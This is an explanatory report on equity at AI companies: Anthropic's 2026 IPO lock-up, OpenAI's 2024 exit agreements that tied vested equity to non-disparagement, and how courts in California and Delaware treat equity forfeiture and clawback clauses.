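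The $232.5 billion is a poor guide to how much staff could spend. None of the $85 billion of RSUs in the count had met their time-worked condition on the day of the listing, so employees would have forfeited all of them if everyone had resigned that day. That averages $16 million per employee, before counting unvested options, and is a firmer basis for estimating the cost of leaving than the total number of awards. Even if every option had vested, staff would have owned only about $142 billion of the pool after paying to exercise them, and would still have owed tax. The pool also leaves out shares that employees had already received, so some of them are richer than it implies.

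*Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…* (Fore, 2026) gives a mean holding of about $44 million, which is the $232.5 billion divided by the number of employees. Few employees held close to that much. Hill, a firm that tracks private companies' shares, estimates that 2,800 people, just over half of the staff, held more than $10 million. The median holding was therefore a little more than $10 million, about a quarter of the mean. The 600 people with more than $100 million, about one employee in nine, together held at least $60 billion.

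This gap is mainly due to when people joined. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four in five of its staff in September 2026 had been there for less than two years. Hill's founder, Andrew Benson, said that joining early mattered more financially than seniority (Firoz, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves 5,100 employees as paper millionaires*). Someone who joined in a junior role in 2023 could well have more than a senior manager hired in 2026. Most of the newer staff will also have vested less than half of their first grant, if it vests evenly over four years.

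Benson also said the company's growth had discouraged people from leaving, because they understood what their equity might become worth. That is plausible, but his firm's estimates measure wealth, not people's reasons for staying, which may have included liking the work. Studies of earlier listings give better evidence on whether staff leave once they can sell.

Estimates of how many employees are worth over $100 million range from 400 to 600. CNBC, whose number Fore uses, reported "at least 400" early hires. A few days later, Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, gave Hill's count of 598, which excludes the seven founders. The two estimates are compatible, because CNBC's figure is a minimum. But the prospectus gives only totals, so outsiders have to model how the awards are distributed. The figure of 598 is more precise than such a model can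 justify, and it would change with the share price.

Totals that include the founders are much larger. Fore puts the combined wealth of the staff and the seven founders at $433 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17. The prospectus figures give a similar total: at that price, the staff awards come to $272 billion and the founders' stakes, each worth about $19.9 billion at $83 a share, come to another $163 billion. Fore says the total fell to about $350 billion when the shares dropped to around $88. The lower price alone would reduce it only to about $392 billion, so the $350 billion figure probably covers different holdings.

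SpaceX's June listing made millionaires of around 4,400 of its about 22,000 employees, or one in five. Hill estimates the share at Anthropic at 96%. A researcher at SpaceX may be as wealthy as one at Anthropic, but she is much less likely to have colleagues who could all afford to leave with her.

### What the lock-up lets staff sell

The customary lock-up is 180 days. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic considered a longer one before the listing. Anthropic settled on releasing shares in batches over about a year.

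Dina (2026) reports in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first trading day. Fore reports that they will be able to sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 earnings.

But the 10% cap applies to current and former staff, directors and officers as a group. Under the final prospectus, they could sell up to 315 million shares in total, according to MarketWatch. At the offer price, those shares were worth about $26 billion, or a ninth of the $232.5 billion.

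The 10% also appears to count unvested equity. If 315 million shares are 10% of the group's holdings, the group holds about 3.15 billion. If nearly all the options and RSUs belong to people in the group, they make up 2.8 billion of these, and members own the remaining 350 million or so outright. MarketWatch's total of about 15.5 billion locked-up shares likewise includes unissued ones.

How much an employee could sell depends on how the company divides the group's allowance. Suppose the researcher with 100,000 RSUs, half of them vested, works at a company that lists on these terms at $80 a share. The table shows what she could sell if her percentages applied only to her vested units, and if they applied to the whole grant. It ignores tax and any units that vest after the listing.

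| | Percentages of vested units | Percentages of the whole grant |
|---|---|---|
| First trading day (10%) | 5,000 units, $400,000 | 10,000 units, $800,000 |
| After the 2026 earnings (35% more) | 17,500 units, $1.4 million | 35,000 units, $2.8 million |
| Total | 22,500 units, $1.8 million | 45,000 units, $3.6 million |
| Vested but not yet saleable | 27,500 units, $2.2 million | 5,000 units, $400,000 |

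She could sell nine-tenths of her vested equity within a few months of the listing under the more generous rule, but less than half under the other. She could sell more than either amount if the company let her use any of the group's allowance that her colleagues left unsold.

Tax could take much of this money. If her RSUs required a listing as well as time worked, the company would deliver all 50,000 vested units at about the same time, and she could owe $2 million in tax while being free to sell only $400,000 of shares. Companies usually withhold some of the shares and pay the tax for the employee. If hers withheld half, she would have 25,000 shares left, and 10% of those would be worth $200,000.

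Because the group includes former employees, she could resign from Anthropic the day after the listing and still sell her vested shares as the lock-up released them.

Other batches come before the earnings. MarketWatch lists up to 303 million shares on December 15, another 303 million on January 5, and 353 million each on January 19 and February 2. These batches include Class N stock, which Anthropic says is held mainly by strategic business partners, so these dates may not apply to employees.

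The largest early release comes on the second full trading day after the 2026 earnings, when about 1.7 billion more shares can be sold. If the reported 35% applies to the staff group's 3.15 billion shares, that group would hold about 1.1 billion of those released, and investors and other holders would hold the other 600 million. More shares can be sold after each later earnings report until the lock-up ends.

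Some holders could also sell in the offering itself. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* that Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than $280 million of stock this way. That was about 1.4% of each founder's stake, a smaller proportion than staff could sell on the first trading day. But an employee limited to selling 10% of her holdings would have needed $2.8 billion of equity to raise $280 million.

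SpaceX employees had to wait to sell, and no existing shareholders sold in the company's offering, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Less than 5% of SpaceX's shares could trade at first, compared with nearly 11% of Anthropic's, counting the offering and the first staff release together. Anthropic's terms were better for an employee who wanted to resign and needed cash in the first week.

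SpaceX's shares fell below their offer price after about a month, and Anthropic's did so after five days. On the morning of November 24, Anthropic's stock was trading at $82.78 during a wider fall in technology shares. Selling 5,000 shares at that price would have brought an employee about $414,000, compared with about $486,000 at the first day's closing price.

MarketWatch argues that each new batch of saleable shares could push Anthropic's price down further. That may happen if many holders sell, but investors already know the dates, so the price may already reflect the extra supply. Axios reported that SpaceX's shares rose despite one of its large releases. Analysts at three brokers began positive coverage of Anthropic in the week its shares fell, with price targets of up to $150. An employee who has to wait until after the earnings report to sell could end up with much more or much less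 than someone who sold on the first day. She can do little about it because lock-ups commonly forbid hedging as well as selling.

### Andrew Ho's unsaleable shares

When Andrew Ho, a researcher, left OpenAI in July 2026, the company had not gone public or set a date for doing so. It had filed confidentially in June to go public, but The New York Times reported later that month that it was considering a delay. Ho had worked there for eight months and was starting a company to sell training data to AI developers. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he had about $700,000 of vested shares, a large part of his net worth. Ho said he was not legally allowed to sell them until after a listing and lock-up period.

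OpenAI's buyback came weeks later and was open to former employees, but Ho had not expected to be able to sell. He had joined eight months before, so a two-year minimum on the age of grants, like the one in the company's earlier sales, would have excluded him whether he stayed or left.

Under OpenAI's old twelve-month cliff, Ho would have left with no equity. Dropping a cliff lets new staff own equity sooner, but it doesn't let them sell it sooner. If Ho's grant was due to vest evenly over four years, he also gave up about $3.5 million of unvested equity at the same share price. He left even though he forfeited most of the grant's value and could not sell the rest.

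The morning after he left, Ho posted on X advising his former colleagues to sell in tender offers if they were eligible. He thought OpenAI's valuation was unlikely to double after a listing but could plausibly fall by half, which would leave him with $350,000. He reasoned that AI companies have to spend more and more on each new model while cheaper competitors catch up, so a small error in forecasting revenue could ruin a company with large debts.

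His posts reached hundreds of thousands of people during a fall in technology shares. Owning shares he could not sell did not stop him from publicly criticising the company's valuation, even though this went against his financial interest. But he was criticising its finances rather than its conduct, and he was starting a business based on his view of what its models still lacked.

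## Finding terms that reach vested equity: OpenAI's exit agreements

People who left OpenAI before May 2024 had to sign a promise never to criticise the company, or it could cancel equity they had already earned.

Unlike unvested equity, these terms did little to keep a researcher in her job, because she lost none of her vested equity by leaving if she signed and kept quiet. They made it expensive to speak afterwards, which mattered most to someone who wanted to leave in order to speak. The terms also grew stronger with time, because vested units accumulate until the holder can sell them, while the unvested part of a grant shrinks. The people who had worked at OpenAI longest, and probably knew most about it, therefore had the most to lose.

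### How the documents fitted together

The equity papers that OpenAI recruits accepted when they joined gave anyone who left 60 days to sign a release of claims or lose their vested units. The papers did not include the text of the release, which staff first saw when they left. A recruit might have thought the condition routine, since many employers ask leavers to give up the right to sue. In *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024), Vox published the letter that OpenAI sent to leavers, which states the 60-day condition in plain language.

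Besides covering lawsuits, the release required leavers to promise not to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed broke it, Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Piper added that people could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign, or if they signed and later broke the promise. Those who signed therefore remained at risk for as long as they held units.

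OpenAI managed staff share sales through a company called Aestas. Vox and CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) describe corporate documents that gave OpenAI broad powers over staff equity:

- It could cancel the vested units of a leaver who did not sign a release within 60 days.
- It could reduce to zero the vested units of anyone it dismissed, at its "sole and absolute discretion".
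- It could buy out a leaver's units at any time for their fair market value, whether or not she wanted to sell.
- It could decide who took part in tender offers.

So OpenAI could still buy out someone who had signed and kept quiet, or exclude her from a sale.

Staff were not sure that "fair market value" protected them. Each time they received units, they had to file a US tax form that gave the grant's fair market value as $0, and some asked OpenAI whether it could therefore take the units back for nothing. The clause probably did not mean that, since a claim on future profits can be worth nothing for tax purposes on the day of the grant and millions of dollars later. OpenAI also told CNBC that it had never required a repurchase at $0. But a holder forced to sell even at a fair price in mid-2024, when investors valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion, would have missed the large gain since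 then.

Employers more often pay departing staff to sign by offering severance, which is extra money on departure. Suppose a researcher has $500,000 in savings and $4 million of vested equity, and her employer offers $60,000 in severance if she signs. If she refuses, she loses the $60,000, a loss of about 0.01 on the logarithmic scale used earlier. Under OpenAI's terms, she could lose the $4 million instead, a loss of 2.2. Very few people could afford to refuse those terms, though the two agreements might look similar.

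The ban on disclosing the agreement also affected people who had never signed it. A recruit who asked former employees about OpenAI might hear only praise or silence and could not tell whether a contract was the reason. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 forum post, argues that the company kept hundreds of former employees from criticising it and that many current staff did not realise this.

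### What leavers heard when they asked for more time

Vox reviewed hundreds of pages of leaked documents and found two cases in which the exit papers expired after seven days. The equity terms gave departing employees 60 days to sign, but that is of little use if the offer lapses after a week and the company doesn't have to send another. A week is also little time to find an employment lawyer who understands profit participation units.

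One employee asked for another week to review the papers, and an OpenAI representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, the representative answered that failing to sign "could impact your equity", that this was true for everyone, and that OpenAI was doing things "by the book".

Vox asked four experts in employment and labour law about that last claim. One of them, the California lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, said it was "egregious and unusual" for a company to threaten to take back vested equity. The next section covers whether a court would have upheld the terms, along with a complaint about them to the US securities regulator.

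Most of the former employees signed. After one refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI sent him different papers. It no longer threatened to cancel his units, but told him that he could not take part in future tender offers or any other sale it arranged unless he signed.

This second threat was nearly as serious as the first, because OpenAI had no plans at the time to list its shares. Anyone shut out from spring 2024 onward would have missed the share sales of December 2024, October 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI could have excluded people from these sales and still truthfully said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity.

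Signing the release didn't guarantee access either, because exit papers that CNBC viewed also required former employees to comply with all applicable company policies, "as determined by OpenAI". Someone who had signed and was considering an interview would have had to guess how the company might interpret those policies.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher. He resigned in 2024 after losing trust in the leadership's ability to handle artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than humans). The confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined still bound him after he left, but he refused to sign the exit papers and so took on no new obligations.

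Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company, though he did not yet know what he would want to say and was a little scared of media attention. He estimated that the equity he was giving up was about 85% of his family's net worth, leaving the family $15 for every $85 he gave up.

TIME put the equity at about $2 million in September 2024. If both figures are right, Kokotajlo's family had about $350,000 apart from the equity. Losing the $2 million would score 1.9 on the logarithmic scale, three times the score for the researcher who had $4 million and gave up $3.47 million by leaving. By this measure, the terms had a very strong hold on Kokotajlo, but he refused to sign.

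After the story became public, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested units, and Kokotajlo confirmed in May 2024 that he still had his, according to *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, a Wikipedia biography. The introduction to a 2025 interview by 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, describes him as having risked $2 million, which is more accurate than the impression short accounts can give that he lost it. But he couldn't have known he would keep the equity when he refused to sign, and he wrote at the time as though it was gone.

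Because he refused to sign, he could tell people that the agreement existed, which those who had signed were forbidden to do. People who admired his choice still debated whether it was the right one. They weighed the good he might have done by signing and giving the money to charity against the value of one informed person being free to speak. One of them argued that he would probably go on to a leading role in AI safety or policy, and that a secret promise of this kind should disqualify a person from such a role.

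Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. In June 2024, he and other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about the dangers of AI. Among other things, they asked companies not to enforce non-disparagement clauses against people who raise concerns about risk, and not to use those people's vested equity to retaliate against them.

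A single refusal shows that the threat could fail even against someone who thought he would lose most of what his family owned. But we can't infer from one case how many people the terms silenced. Some who signed may have had nothing critical to say, and others may have had children to support or less confidence that they would find another job.

### How OpenAI withdrew the terms

Piper published her first report on Friday, May 17, 2024. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, a researcher on long-term AI risks, had resigned earlier that week.

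The next day, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He admitted that earlier exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity and said it should never have been there. He also invited worried former employees who had signed the old papers to contact him, which would have meant each of them asking the chief executive personally for permission to criticise his company.

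Vox published the leaked documents on Wednesday, May 22. The same day, Altman, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and chief operating officer Brad Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

On Thursday, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from their earlier promises not to disparage the company. These changes came six days after the first report on the terms, which by Kwon's account dated from 2019.

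The release did not cover people with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. Companies usually negotiate such terms individually with senior people, so the exception probably applied to a small number of former employees who knew a great deal. Former employees also still had to keep OpenAI's information confidential, so a researcher could now say she thought the company was reckless but might not be able to reveal the internal evidence that had convinced her.

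Outsiders could not easily check who was free to speak. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* notes how few people had publicly confirmed their release. The name comes from the "warrant canary", a notice on a company's website that it has never had to hand over customer data in secret. If the company later has to do so, it removes the notice, which lets readers infer what happened. Similarly, a former employee who is free to criticise OpenAI can say so, while one who is still bound may have to stay silent. Silence is only weak evidence that someone is bound, because many people who are free to speak prefer not to discuss their old contracts in public.

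OpenAI's promise not to cancel vested units was general enough to protect dismissed staff as well as those who resigned. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) describes the kind of dispute in which this could matter. Three dismissed employees say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. Under the earlier documents, dismissing them would have been enough to let OpenAI reduce their vested equity to zero, whichever side was right.

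The promise in the 2024 letter also referred to vested "units", but OpenAI replaced its profit participation units with ordinary shares in 2025. The letter may not cover those shares, so someone leaving today should check the documents that govern them.

### What the executives had signed

Altman wrote in his apology that he "did not know this was happening" and should have. But the incorporation documents of the company that handled staff equity, dated April 10, 2023, contained the clauses on cancelling units and blocking sales. Vox found that all three signatures on the documents' signature page were Altman's.

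Other executives had signed the documents sent to departing employees. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, signed the letter with the 60-day condition, and Lightcap signed the non-disparagement agreement.

In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, Kwon wrote that the provision had existed since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. He took the blame for the delay. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly. Kwon said the company was sorry for the distress it had caused and had been working to fix the problem as fast as it could.

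Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggest Altman knew about the terms. They certainly show that he had the chance to know. Chief executives sign many long legal documents without reading them closely, and lawyers may have drafted these from an earlier version. This is a weaker defence for the letter to leavers, which stated the condition in a single sentence. It also doesn't explain why staff who dealt with leavers knew the terms well enough to threaten people with them, and told people that they applied to everyone.

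The question came up again in April 2025, when twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them, Todor Markov, had worked at OpenAI during the events in question but was now a researcher at Anthropic, a competitor. In a declaration partly reported by Fortune (2025), he called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said Altman had directly lied to staff about how much he knew about OpenAI's treatment of departing employees and how involved he was in it. In May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, so the trial did not settle Markov's accusation.

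OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested units. This may well be true, and no former employee is known to have contradicted it. But most people signed, so OpenAI rarely had any reason to carry out the threat, and the lack of cancellations is little evidence of how much influence the terms had.

### Former staff and the share sales

Even after May 2024, former employees could own vested equity that OpenAI might not let them sell. Late that month, one asked the company in writing whether it would ever exclude people from tender offers or force them to sell, and said that he and others needed answers before they could "feel safe from retaliation". Another employee, who resigned in early June, posted on an internal channel that his trust in the leadership was "completely broken".

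OpenAI had held three rounds of sales by then: in mid-2021, between April and June 2023, and between November 2023 and March 2024. CNBC found from internal documents that OpenAI divided sellers into three groups. Current employees sold first. Former employees usually sold months later and, in at least two rounds, could sell up to $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Former employees who had joined competitors could not take part in the tender offer and had to sell directly to OpenAI or to investors it had approved.

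With one sale round a year, someone with $10 million of vested units could sell everything in a single round if she stayed, but would need five rounds if she left. Under the old exit agreement, she would risk losing her unsold units if she criticised the company during those years. The limit on sales therefore made the non-disparagement clause more effective, because it kept former employees' equity at risk for longer.

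OpenAI defended the separate groups. It said it dealt with former employees later to avoid delaying the sale for current staff, and to find out how much current staff wanted to sell before making commitments to anyone else. It said it kept competitors' employees apart because the law required it to give all buyers and sellers in a tender offer certain information, which had included detailed financial data and unannounced dealings with Microsoft.

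That is a fair reason to keep Anthropic's staff out of the official offer, but it doesn't explain why someone who had left for a university could sell only a fifth as much as a former colleague. OpenAI also said that all eligible employees could sell at the same price, wherever they worked and whatever they had signed. But a good price helps people less if they can sell only a small part of their holding.

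Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be taking an aggressive approach, but that many private companies keep a lot of discretion over the resale of their shares. Larry Albukerk, whose firm helps technology workers sell such shares, thought the policy was bad for morale because all current employees will eventually leave.

Later in June, OpenAI backed down on most of this. It set the same sales limit for current and former staff, let people who worked for competitors take part in sales, and said it would not enforce any clause forcing holders to sell at fair market value, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). It also promised to revise its equity documents to match.

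Current employees still had priority if holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy, so former staff had a smaller guaranteed amount in the December 2024 sale.

The June policy did not change another advantage of staying at OpenAI. The company had held "donation rounds", in which current employees could give some of their vested equity to charity and receive a tax benefit. It had told staff that it would probably offer these only to active employees. An employee who planned to give away most of her money might have had a strong reason to delay resigning until after the next round.

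### What other companies have disclosed

In the summer of 2024, a critic of Anthropic wrote that the company, like OpenAI, had asked at least some employees to promise never to disparage it and never to reveal the promise. He relied on private information and knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity.

In a public forum reply that July, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity. It had, he said, included such clauses by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had decided that they conflicted with its mission and had begun removing them in June. He wrote that people who had already signed were free to disclose it, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns about the company.

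Anthropic's terms put less money at risk than OpenAI's had, because a leaver who turned down the severance agreement lost the severance but kept her equity. But Anthropic's concession was narrower in one way. OpenAI released most former staff from the whole non-disparagement promise, while McCandlish's assurance about past agreements concerned safety. A former Anthropic employee who wanted to criticise how the company treated its customers, for instance, would have had less to rely on.

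SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has had some of the harshest known terms. TechCrunch reported in March 2024 that the company could buy back vested shares within six months of an employee's departure. It could also ban people from tender offers if it judged they had acted dishonestly towards it or broken its written policies. If it fired an employee for cause (serious misconduct), it could buy back their shares for nothing.

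Those reports date from before SpaceX bought xAI and listed its shares. A ban on tender offers matters much less once a holder can sell on a stock exchange, and companies often give up their repurchase rights when they list. But an xAI researcher whose units became SpaceX units in February 2026 would need to read her award agreement to know which terms apply to her.

Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta can sell their shares soon after vesting, so their employers can take back little of what they have earned. These companies can still ask departing staff to stay silent in exchange for severance, or restrict where they work next. According to press reports in 2025, Google DeepMind has paid some staff in Britain not to join competitors for up to a year.

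### Clauses to look for

An offer letter seldom contains the terms that affect vested equity. It normally states the size of the grant and refers to an equity plan, which sets the rules for everyone, and an award agreement, which covers that grant. Either may refer to the company's bylaws, a shareholders' agreement or policies that the company can change later. At OpenAI, some of the broadest powers over vested equity were in a separate company's incorporation documents, which few recruits would have thought to ask for.

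| Clause | What to check | Where it usually is |
|---|---|---|
| Release of claims | Does the holder lose vested equity, or only severance, if she doesn't sign? How long does she have? | Equity plan, award agreement, separation letter |
| Non-disparagement | How long does it last? Does it bind the company too? Does it exempt safety concerns and reports to the authorities? | Separation or severance agreement, sometimes the employment contract |
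| Secrecy about the agreement | May she tell a lawyer, a new employer or the public that it exists? | Confidentiality section of the separation agreement |
| Cancellation after dismissal | Does it reach vested equity? How does the plan define "cause", and who decides? | Equity plan, often in the definitions |
| Competition | Does she lose equity, or access to sales, if she joins a rival? | Award agreement, employment contract |
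| Repurchase right | When can the company buy the shares back, and at what price? | Award agreement, shareholders' agreement |
| Limits on transfer | Does a private sale need the company's consent? | Bylaws, shareholders' agreement |
| Tender offers | Can former staff sell at the same time and up to the same limit? | Tender documents, internal policy |
| Exercise period | How many months does a leaver have to exercise her options? | Option agreement |
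| Clawback policy | Does it cover all staff or only executives? What triggers it? | Separate company policy |
| Power to amend | Can the company change the terms of existing grants without the holder's consent? | Last pages of the equity plan |

Recruits should look closely for the phrase "sole discretion", which can make a narrow clause broad, and for any mention of a document that is not attached. If an award depends on signing a release "in a form acceptable to the company", the recruit should ask to see that form before she accepts the job, while the company is still trying to hire her.

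A listed company usually files its equity plan and standard award agreements with its registration statement or annual report, so outsiders can read them. Exit agreements for ordinary staff rarely appear in these filings. An employee at a private company should save copies of her own equity papers, if company rules allow it, because on the day she resigns she may lose access to the system that stores them.

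## Judging whether forfeiture and clawback terms would stand in law

OpenAI withdrew its exit terms in 2024 before any court had ruled on them, so nobody knows for certain whether it could have cancelled vested equity. But courts have decided similar disputes between other companies and former staff, including a stockbroker, a plant manager and the finance director of a mobile games company.

A lawyer reading a researcher's contract would ask which state's law governs it, because California and Delaware law differ on some of the most important points. The lawyer would also ask whether the equity had vested, what the researcher received in return for any promises she made later, and what she did to trigger the loss. A court may treat joining a rival, criticising the company and taking confidential files quite differently, even if one clause covers all three.

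### Unvested equity in California

David Schachter, a stockbroker at a company that later became part of Citigroup, chose to take 5% of his 1995 pay in company stock, at a 25% discount. The stock vested after two years. He resigned in March 1996, before any of it had vested, and lost 82 shares along with the pay he had used to buy them. California employers must pay all earned wages when someone leaves, so he argued that the company owed him the cash.

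In *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009), the California Supreme Court ruled for the company. It agreed that restricted stock is a form of wages, but held that an employee earns incentive pay only by meeting its conditions, which often include staying for a set time. Schachter had accepted that condition and then left early, so he had earned neither the shares nor the cash.

Schachter also asked for a proportional share, as Californians get for unused holiday. The court refused because holiday pay rewards work already done, while incentive pay is meant to persuade people to stay. So a researcher who resigns after 23 months has earned none of a block of RSUs that vests after 24. Her case is weaker than Schachter's in one respect, because he had given up salary for his stock and she probably received hers on top of her salary.

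A dismissed employee has a better argument. Under Citigroup's plan, someone dismissed without cause lost the stock but got the cash back, without interest. The California Supreme Court thought this was consistent with the general rule that one party to a contract may not stop the other from completing it. It quoted state guidance that an employee dismissed without good cause may be able to recover at least a proportional share of a promised bonus.

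Suppose a company dismisses the researcher with 100,000 RSUs after eleven months of a one-year cliff. Under the court's reasoning, she might claim 22,917 of the 25,000 units that were about to vest, worth about $917,000 at the original price of $40. But equity plans usually provide that vesting stops when an employee leaves for any reason, and the court was not considering such a plan. She could use the claim in negotiations but could not count on winning it.

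### Whether vested equity is earned pay

Once equity has vested, the same reasoning helps the employee, because she has met the condition and so earned the pay. California forbids employers to take back wages they have already paid. Section 206.5 of the state's Labor Code also forbids them to make an employee sign away a wage claim to receive wages they already owe her. If vested units are wages, a company cannot require a departing employee to sign a release to keep them.

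An employee could also rely on ordinary contract law. A promise normally binds someone only if she receives something in return, known as consideration. Severance can be consideration for a promise of silence because the company doesn't otherwise owe it. Letting her keep equity she already owns can't be, because it gives her nothing new.

The company would reply that the employee never owned the equity outright. OpenAI's staff, for instance, had accepted the release condition when they joined. On this view, the grant itself was the consideration, and the employee had already agreed to its conditions.

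The Delaware Supreme Court took a similar view of timing in February 2026, in North American Fire v. Doorly. The company had dismissed a senior executive after learning he had formed a competing business, and he forfeited both his vested and unvested units as a result, according to Fisher Phillips' *Employers Get a Win on Enforceability of Equity-Linked Restrictive Covenants in Delaware*. The company then sued to enforce the non-compete and other promises he had made in return for those units.

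A lower court dismissed the case because the executive had forfeited the equity he received in exchange for his promises. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed (Micheletti, Parker and West, *Delaware Supreme Court Holds That Automatic Forfeiture Provision Does Not Invalidate Contract*, 2026). Courts judge consideration at the time of the contract, so losing the equity later does not cancel the promises (Duane Morris, *Delaware Supreme Court Holds Restrictive Covenant Consideration Is Measured at Formation*, 2026). In Delaware, an employee can therefore lose all her equity and still be bound by the promises she made in exchange for it.

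That helps a company only with promises that were in the original contract. Someone leaving OpenAI could have argued that she had agreed to give up her right to sue the company but not her right to criticise it, and could have offered to sign an ordinary release drafted by her own lawyer. Her argument would have been weaker if the original papers had let the company choose the release's wording.

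The type of equity matters too. In January 2018, the mobile games company Skillz dismissed Gautam Shah and cancelled about 60,000 vested options. Six days earlier, he had asked to discuss his pay and his future at the company. Skillz then searched his email, found that he had forwarded a confidential report to his personal account, and dismissed him the same day without asking him to explain. Under its equity plan, dismissal for cause ended all his options at once, and "cause" included any act "injurious" to the company.

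A jury decided that Skillz had broken its contracts with Shah. In *Shah v. Skillz Inc* (2024), the California Court of Appeal set his damages at $6.694 million but held that stock options are not wages, because they are rights to buy shares and have no fixed value when the company grants them. Shah could therefore recover the value of his options but not punitive damages or his lawyers' fees.

Skillz had argued for damages based on the options' value on the day it dismissed him, nearly three years before it listed its shares. The California Court of Appeal instead used the average price after the lock-up ended. The judges wrote that a private startup could otherwise take options from dismissed staff "with relative impunity", because the options would be worth so little at the time.

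The ruling leaves the status of some RSUs unclear. The judges distinguished options from restricted stock, which has a calculable value and which the employee receives immediately. A share delivered under an RSU fits that description well, but a vested unit that the company has not yet delivered fits it less well. OpenAI's old profit units looked more like options, so replacing them with ordinary shares probably strengthened its staff's legal position.

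### Losing equity for joining a competitor

Delaware courts are much more willing than California's to let a company withhold equity from someone who joins a rival. The leading case concerned six former partners of Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial services firm. Their partnership agreement entitled them to payments over the four years after they left, but let the firm stop paying anyone who competed with it. All six joined competitors within a year, and the firm withheld between just under $100,000 and more than $5 million from each.

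A lower court held that the clause was an unreasonable restraint of trade. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed in a January 2024 opinion. It treated the clause as a condition the partners had to meet to be paid. They were free to work for a competitor and chose to do so, knowing they would lose the payments. Lawyers call this reasoning the employee choice doctrine. Delaware judges check whether a non-compete agreement is reasonable because it can stop someone earning a living in her field. The Supreme Court saw much less need to check a clause that only costs her money.

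Quinn Emanuel's *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie* (2024) advised employers not to read too much into the court's decision in that case. The partners were senior and well paid, and the court had relied partly on a partnership statute and left room for exceptions such as bad faith. The firm thought the ruling did not extend beyond partnership agreements.

The court extended the rule to RSUs before the end of the year. Robert Rutledge managed a plant in Florida for LKQ, a car parts company, on a salary of $109,000. His RSU agreements said that if he joined a competitor within nine months of leaving, he would forfeit the units, the shares he had received and the proceeds of any he had sold. He resigned in 2021 and joined a competitor. LKQ sued for eight years of proceeds, which came to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

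The federal courts found Rutledge's separate non-compete agreement too broad to enforce under Illinois law, but Delaware law governed the RSUs. *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge* (Seitz, 2024) held that the employee choice doctrine applied to the RSUs even though the forfeiture clause covered stock that had vested and been sold long before. Ogletree Deakins reports that the federal appeals court then sent the case back for a decision only on whether Rutledge had broken the agreements. If he had, he would have to repay the money whether or not the terms were reasonable.

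Seitz left open whether a court would enforce a clawback that reached so far back, and caused so much hardship, that an unsophisticated employee had no real choice. That exception might help a plant manager, but an AI researcher with several million dollars of stock would struggle to convince a judge that she was unsophisticated, even if the stock was nearly all she had.

Delaware judges reasoned that people should keep to conditions they accepted. Neither case was about criticism, but a company could try the same argument against someone who had agreed to forfeit equity for criticising it. The Cantor Fitzgerald opinion also describes a dispute closer to OpenAI's terms. One partner, Brad Ainslie, refused to sign a release of claims, so the firm also withheld a payment that did not depend on whether he competed. The lower court allowed this, and he did not appeal.

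OpenAI's for-profit arm began as a limited partnership, and Delaware lets partnership agreements include penalties and forfeitures that would be unenforceable in an ordinary contract. OpenAI could therefore have made a respectable case in Delaware for its release condition, but a weaker one for the promise of lifelong silence it had added.

### A Californian working for a Delaware company

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies with headquarters in California. If one of them cancelled a researcher's vested shares because she joined the other, she would want a California court to hear the case.

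California has long refused to enforce non-compete agreements, and in 1965 its Supreme Court barred a company from stopping a former employee's pension because he had joined a competitor. Quinn Emanuel cites that decision, Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley, and a 1971 ruling to the same effect. California therefore treats such a forfeiture as an unlawful penalty for changing jobs, whereas Delaware judges regard it as the result of the employee's free choice. Since 2024 California law has also treated non-compete terms as void regardless of where the employee signed them.

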